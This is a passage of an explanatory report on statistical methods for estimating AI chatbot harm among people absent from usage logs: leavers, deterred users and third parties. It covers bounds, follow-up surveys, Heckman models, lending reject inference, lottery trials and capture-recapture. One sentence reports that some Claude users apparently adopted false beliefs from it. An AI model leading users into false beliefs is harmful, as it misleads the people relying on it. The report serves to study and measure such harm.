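Ranges like these are often too wide to act on. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach in 1954 but later decided that the ranges were too wide to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should admit when their data can't support a precise answer. He argues that the assumption that data are missing at random, which simple inverse-probability weighting makes, is rarely credible when researchers have only observed people passively.

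A compromise is to add assumptions one at a time and report how much each one narrows the range, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends.

| Assumption about the 1,600 leavers | Possible harm rate among all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% to 17.1% |
| 600 of them left for reasons unrelated to harm | 1.2% to 11.8% |
| They were at least as likely to come to harm as those who stayed | 1.3% to 17.1% |
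| They were at least as likely, but no more than ten times as likely | 1.3% to 3.2% |

The second row uses an idea that *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies to an HIV survey in Malawi. Some people's results were missing because of careless data collection or because they had moved away, and the researchers treated these absences as unrelated to HIV status. In the chatbot example, 600 people might have lost access when their employer cancelled a contract. If the cancellation had nothing to do with harm, the other 9,400 people should have about the same rate of harm as all 10,000, so the range is 111 to 1,111 cases in 9,400.

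The last row gives a range that an operator could use, but most of the narrowing comes from the assumed limit of ten times, which nothing in the logs supports. Someone who thinks 20 times is possible should get a different range. Writing the limit down at least lets people who disagree about the range see why.

Bounds are even less informative about whether a system causes harm. Each person either used the system or didn't, so their outcome under the other choice is always missing. For a yes-or-no outcome, this makes the range for the average effect 100 percentage points wide. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such ranges often include zero, so they can't show whether the effect is harmful, helpful or absent.

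### Asking a random sample of the people who left

The operator can learn far more by contacting some of the leavers. Suppose it picks 400 of the 1,600 at random, all of them reply, and 20 say they were harmed. At that 5% rate, there would be about 80 cases among all the leavers. Adding the 111 cases among those who stayed gives 191, or 1.9% of the whole group, close to the example's true total of 190. The 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 2.3%.

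These 400 interviews narrow the range more than any number of additional conversations with current users would. Random selection is essential because an open invitation to former users might draw the angriest first, and their answers would have the same problem as one-star reviews.

The gap opens again if some of the 400 don't reply. Suppose only 200 do, and 10 of them came to harm. The rate among respondents is still 5%, but the other 200 might all be fine or might all have come to harm. The share of the sample that came to harm is then between 2.5% and 52.5%, and the overall rate is between 1.5% and 9.5%. The width of this range has a simple formula:

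share who left × share of them who don't reply = 16% × 50% = 8 percentage points

At the 0.6% reply rate of the in-product surveys described earlier, the range would be 15.9 points wide, almost as wide as with no survey. A small survey with a high response rate is therefore much better than a huge one that most people ignore.

The operator can also follow up with the people who didn't reply. Suppose interviewers choose 50 of the 200 at random and phone them until they have reached them all. If 4 of the 50 were harmed, that suggests 16 cases among the 200. The estimate for the original sample of 400 is then 26 cases instead of 20, and the overall estimate rises from 1.9% to about 2.2%. If 10 of the 50 instead never answer, the remaining uncertainty from non-response is 1.6 points, a tenth of what it was before the survey.

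Interviews will miss some people. Someone who used a chatbot without an account left no contact details, and someone who deleted an account over privacy concerns may not want to hear from the company. Independent interviewers might get more replies. People can also report only the harm they recognize, so anyone who adopted a false belief, as some Claude users seemed to, probably wouldn't mention it to an interviewer.

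A follow-up also shows only what happened before people left, not what would have happened if they had stayed or how people who never tried the system would have fared. No AI company seems to have published a harm survey of randomly chosen former users, although a company that keeps email addresses could do one within weeks.

### Heckman's two equations

Heckman's selection model tries to estimate outcomes for missing people without contacting them. Its two equations describe participation and harm:

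a person takes part if a + b·x + c·z + u > 0

harm = d + e·x + v

Here *x* stands for recorded traits such as age, and *z* for something that affects participation but not harm. The terms *u* and *v* contain everything the analyst can't see, and the other letters are numbers to estimate. If unseen worries make people avoid a chatbot and also suffer more harm when they use it, *u* and *v* are negatively correlated, and participants suffer less harm than their recorded traits would predict.

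In Heckman's method, the analyst first estimates each person's chance of taking part, *p*, and converts it into a correction, λ, that grows as *p* shrinks. If *u* follows a bell curve, λ is 0.20 when *p* is 90% and 1.16 when *p* is 30%. The analyst then fits the harm equation with λ as an extra variable. The size of λ's effect shows how strongly unseen causes link participation and harm.

In a made-up example, a lottery gives half of a population free access to a chatbot. In that half, 90% use it, and users average a harm score of 4.80 out of 10. In the other half, 30% use it, and users average 3.84. The lottery made the halves alike, so the difference of 0.96 must come from who chose to use the chatbot. The selection correction, λ, is 0.20 for the first half and 1.16 for the second. These values also differ by 0.96, so each unit of λ lowers the average by 1 point. Adding λ back to each average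 gives 5.0, the estimate for the whole population, including people who never used the chatbot.

The lottery is the *z* in this example. Without it, λ would depend only on *x*, which also affects harm directly. The analyst could then separate the two effects only by assuming an exact bell curve, and small departures from that shape could change the estimate.

Finding a suitable *z* is hard because reputation affects both equations. A chatbot known for frank medical answers attracts people with different questions, who may also trust its answers more. A scandal drives some people away and makes others more careful about what they type. Launch dates that differ between countries look more promising, but the countries also differ in language and health services. Even a price cut could affect harm directly, by letting people use the chatbot for longer.

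Random assignment is the most reliable source, and it doesn't have to involve invitations. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the example of a bank that assigns loan applications to its officers at random. Strict and lenient officers approve different numbers of people, but the officer an applicant gets doesn't affect whether they would repay. The researchers tested this with ten simulated officers. A chatbot company that already assigns users at random to stricter and more lenient versions of its model could do something similar, as long as both versions give the same answers whenever they answer.

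The same factor can narrow Manski's bounds without assuming a bell curve. Suppose a lottery gives some users a reward for staying in contact, and the operator learns what happened to 95% of those users instead of 84%. If 1.7% of the rewarded group are known to have been harmed, the group's rate must be between 1.7% and 6.7%. Since the lottery made the groups alike, that range applies to everyone.

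No published study seems to have used Heckman's model to estimate harm among people who avoid an AI system, but banks have tried it on a similar problem.

### What lenders learn from loans they would have refused

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan. Lenders build the scores they use for future loan decisions from past loans, so they also need to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference.

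Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had unusually good data for testing this. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have turned down. Borrowers fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans Monedo had approved in the usual way.

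Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If that range applies to these data, between 73% and 84% of the people it normally rejected would have failed to repay. At a 30% acceptance rate, worst-case bounds based only on accepted applicants would have put the share of all applicants who failed to repay between 12% and 82%. That range includes the true figure of 66% but is too wide to be much help in estimating it.

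Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random loans to test statistical corrections. They measured how often each score rated a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one. With no correction, this happened 79.8% of the time. Heckman's two-step method, combined with a modern prediction program, raised the rate slightly to 80.3%. A version of Heckman's model designed for yes-or-no outcomes lowered it to 74.4%. The researchers' own method, which gradually adds rejected applicants with guessed outcomes to the training data, reached 81.7%.

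Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that Heckman's model did badly partly because Monedo's approvals were automated and depended almost entirely on recorded traits. In their simulations, the model beat their own method only when staff overrode more than 20% of the automated decisions for reasons not in the data. People avoid chatbots for many reasons that don't appear in any log, so the model might suit them better than it suited Monedo's applicants. But a chatbot company without the equivalent of the 1,967 random loans couldn't tell whether the correction had helped or hurt.

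Such samples are rare even in banking because, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out, a lender can collect one only by lending to people it expects not to repay. Borrowers defaulted on about 1,300 of Monedo's random loans.

For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to answer a random share of the requests it normally refuses and see what happened to the people who asked. The results might not last, because once word spread that the chatbot sometimes answered such requests, more people would make them, and they might differ from the people in the experiment. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes cases where a published rule affects both whose outcomes the decision-maker can see and how people behave.

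The ethical objections are more serious. A lender that approves risky applicants mainly risks its own money, although some borrowers are left with debts they can't pay. A chatbot that answered random requests for weapon instructions would endanger strangers who had never agreed to take part. Someone in a crisis who asks for dangerous information may not be able to give meaningful consent. If 5% of 2,000 such answers led to harm, measuring that rate would harm about 100 people.

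Operators can get some of this information more safely. They can have a model write the answers in private and ask experts how dangerous those answers are, although this doesn't show what the person asking would have done with them. They can also study prompts that a model already sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, as Kireyev did. The case for a real experiment is strongest for borderline requests, such as questions about the dose of a common medicine, where refusing may also do harm. Even then, an ethics committee should review the plan. No developer seems to have published an experiment that deliberately answered a random share of the requests its policy forbids.

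### Offering access by lottery

An operator can learn about deterred users without forcing anyone to use its system or relaxing any safeguard. In a randomised encouragement design, researchers choose by lottery who receives an invitation, a reminder or free access. They then follow both groups, including people who never open the app.

Suppose 10,000 people have avoided a chatbot, and a lottery gives 5,000 of them a free subscription. After six months, 30% of this group have used it, compared with 10% of the others. In the first group, 3.0% have come to some serious harm of any kind, compared with 2.6% in the second. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is the effect of the offer. It covers the whole group, including the 70% who ignored it. Dividing by the difference in use gives the effect of using the chatbot:

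0.4 ÷ (30% − 10%) = 2 percentage points

This second figure applies only to people who used the chatbot because of the offer, about a fifth of the total. It doesn't cover the 10% who would have used it anyway or the 70% who stayed away despite free access. Those who stayed away are probably the people the chatbot's reputation deterred most. A stronger incentive would reach more of them, but some would refuse any incentive.

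The estimate is also very imprecise. Only 20 more people came to harm in the first group than in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the effect of the offer runs from −0.25 to 1.05 percentage points. Dividing by 0.2 makes it five times as wide, from about −1.2 to 5.2 points. For rare harms such as psychosis, even a trial with 10,000 people would be much too small.

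The division works only if the offer deters no one who would otherwise have used the chatbot, and if it affects harm only by changing who uses it. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) shows how the second condition can fail. Researchers offered GPT-4 to a random group of students in a large online programming class, with an email and an introduction describing the tool's advantages and disadvantages. Reading this could change how students worked even if they never used GPT-4, so the researchers reported the effect of the offer separately from the effect on those who took it up. The offer reduced engagement with the course overall, while students who adopted the tool did better on exams.

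One of the largest experiments on whether chatbots relieve loneliness took place in France in 2026, with 12,365 adults (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest continued as usual. Those asked to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, had more depressed moods and ate more dinners alone. But they found the conversations pleasant on average, so user ratings might have missed these effects.

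The main measure in the *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) was the effect of the assignment, whether or not people followed the instructions. The researchers also asked participants how many days they had talked to AI, but didn't look at any conversations. If participants exaggerated, dividing the effect of the assignment by their reported use would underestimate the effect of an actual conversation.

Randomised trials can also lose participants, and Fréget and colleagues expected to lose 20% of theirs. If equal shares of both groups drop out for similar reasons, the comparison stays fair. Otherwise, they planned to use Lee bounds, which trim the group that lost fewer people until both groups have the same share left. Suppose 84% of the control group and 80% of the AI group finish. The analyst removes about 4.8% of the control group's finishers, calculates the effect once with the loneliest removed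 and once with the least lonely removed, and reports both results. This range is much narrower than Manski's because it depends on the difference in dropout between the groups rather than on total dropout. But it covers only the effect on people who would have finished in either group, and it assumes that assignment doesn't make some people more likely to drop out and others less likely.

This trial comes close to estimating what would happen if people who don't talk to chatbots about personal matters started doing so. But participants came from an online survey panel and chose their own AI tool, so the results provide little evidence about people who avoid one company's product because of its reputation. No published trial seems to have offered a specific chatbot by lottery to people deterred by its reputation and then measured harm.

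### What people lose by going without

Researchers can learn what deterred users lose by asking current users to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, spent more time socialising and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again.

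Participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, so staying away from a chatbot may have some benefits. But the two weeks away may also have slowed their work or left medical questions unanswered, and a loneliness score doesn't measure either.

These people were also willing to give up AI for a study. They had to give up every assistant, whereas someone who avoids ChatGPT because of its reputation can immediately switch to Gemini. A person who left after a refusal during a crisis may also have lost much more than someone who mostly used ChatGPT to write emails.

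The results of such trials depend heavily on what people do instead of using the chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks on either a companion chatbot or word games, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness. A deterred user who talks to friends instead of a chatbot is therefore in a different position from one who plays word games.

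Trials that give everyone a chatbot can't measure this loss. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this because the trial had no group without a chatbot. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, but participants chose how long to use it, and lonelier people may have chosen to use it more.

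Another option, included in the French trial's plan, is to ask people how many euros they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a week. The answers combine all of AI's benefits in one number, but someone who doesn't realise that a chatbot has been giving them bad advice will ask for too much.

Embarrassment can bias answers in the opposite direction. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, surveyed 1,989 people about their interest in using AI for different purposes, from practical tasks to romance. Respondents rated other people's interest higher than their own, and the gap was larger for less popular purposes. Ash and colleagues conclude that stigma makes people understate their interest. If so, people would also understate in surveys what they lose when a companion app becomes stricter.

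### Incidents that appear on no list

Follow-ups and trials don't reach third parties, who may not know which system harmed them. Surveys of the general population reach some of them. If several organisations keep lists of incidents, capture-recapture may also help, because the overlap between the lists gives a rough indication of how many incidents are missing from all of them.

Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later catch a second group. If 30% of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about 30% of all the animals. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the simplest formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

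total = size of list A × size of list B ÷ number on both lists

Suppose a newspaper archive lists 60 incidents in which AI harmed someone, a helpline lists 40, and 12 appear on both. The estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200. The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are missing from both.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. If journalists found many of their stories through the helpline, 24 incidents might be on both lists. The formula would then give a total of 100, although the true number was still 200. If people called the helpline because they wanted to avoid publicity, only 6 might be on both, and the estimate would be 400.

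The estimate can also be wrong when the organisations never communicate, because some incidents are easier to notice than others. Suppose 100 incidents each have a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and another 100 each have a 10% chance. Each list then has about 60 incidents, with about 26 on both, and the estimate is 138 instead of 200. Incidents that nobody would ever report have no effect on the lists, so the method can't count them.

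*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that two large public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, probably draw on many of the same sources and share the limits of news reporting. A widely covered deepfake case is likely to be in both, while a private one is likely to be in neither, so applying the formula to these databases would give too low a total. The first database also includes near harms in its definition of an incident, while the second has a separate category for hazards that could plausibly lead to one. A researcher would have to make the definitions match before counting the overlap.

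At least one study has applied capture-recapture to AI, though to count actions rather than people. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether the method could count an AI agent's actions when the logs had lost some of them. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while interrupting the systems that collected the logs. Two logs recorded actions as they happened, and a third source showed their lasting effects, such as a changed customer record.

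The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs when the estimate used all three sources, but in only 10 when it used just the two logs. Both logs had lost records during the same interruptions, so their overlap gave little information about what was missing from both. The two-log estimates were on average about 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Theodoro had already excluded 23 other runs for technical faults.

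In other tests, the estimate failed and nothing in the output showed it, so an analyst has to find out how each list gets its information before trusting the total. For AI incidents, a hospital's records and a news archive would probably be a better pair than two news archives.

Matching records is also difficult. When Theodoro matched them by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, different actions with the same effect looked like one action. In one of his test environments, the share of intervals that contained the true number fell from about 95% to 40%. Incident reports often leave out victims' names, so two reports about fake nude images at a school could easily describe different cases.

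Estimating harm also requires converting a count of incidents into a count of people. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses the same problem for deaths at sea, where an incident can involve one death or many, with a statistical model that estimates both the number of unreported incidents and the number of deaths in them. Multiplying the number of unreported AI incidents by the average number of victims in reported ones would probably overestimate the total, because incidents with many victims are harder to miss. No published study seems to have used capture-recapture to estimate how many people AI has harmed.

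### Which method reaches whom

An operator will usually need more than one of these methods, because no single method covers people who stopped using the model, people who were deterred from using it, and third parties. The table also includes weighting and victim surveys from earlier sections.

| Method | Absent people it can reach | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Any group whose size the operator knows | None about harm, but the group's size must be right |
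| Weighting or post-stratification | People similar to some who remain in the data | Within each group, harm doesn't affect who appears |
| Random follow-up | Leavers whom interviewers can still contact | Non-respondents resemble respondents, and people recognise harm |
| Heckman's model | Leavers and deterred users whose traits are on record | Some factor affects participation but not harm, and the unseen causes follow the assumed curve |
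| Answering a random share of refused requests | People who ask and would normally get a refusal | The experiment doesn't change who asks or what they ask |
| Randomised encouragement | Deterred users who would accept an offer | The offer affects harm only by changing use |
| Asking current users to stop | Deterred users, indirectly | They would gain or lose about as much as the volunteers |
| Capture-recapture | Users and third parties whose cases could have reached a list | The lists are independent, and all cases are equally easy to notice |
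| Victim surveys | Third parties, whether or not they use AI | Victims know what happened and will tell an interviewer |
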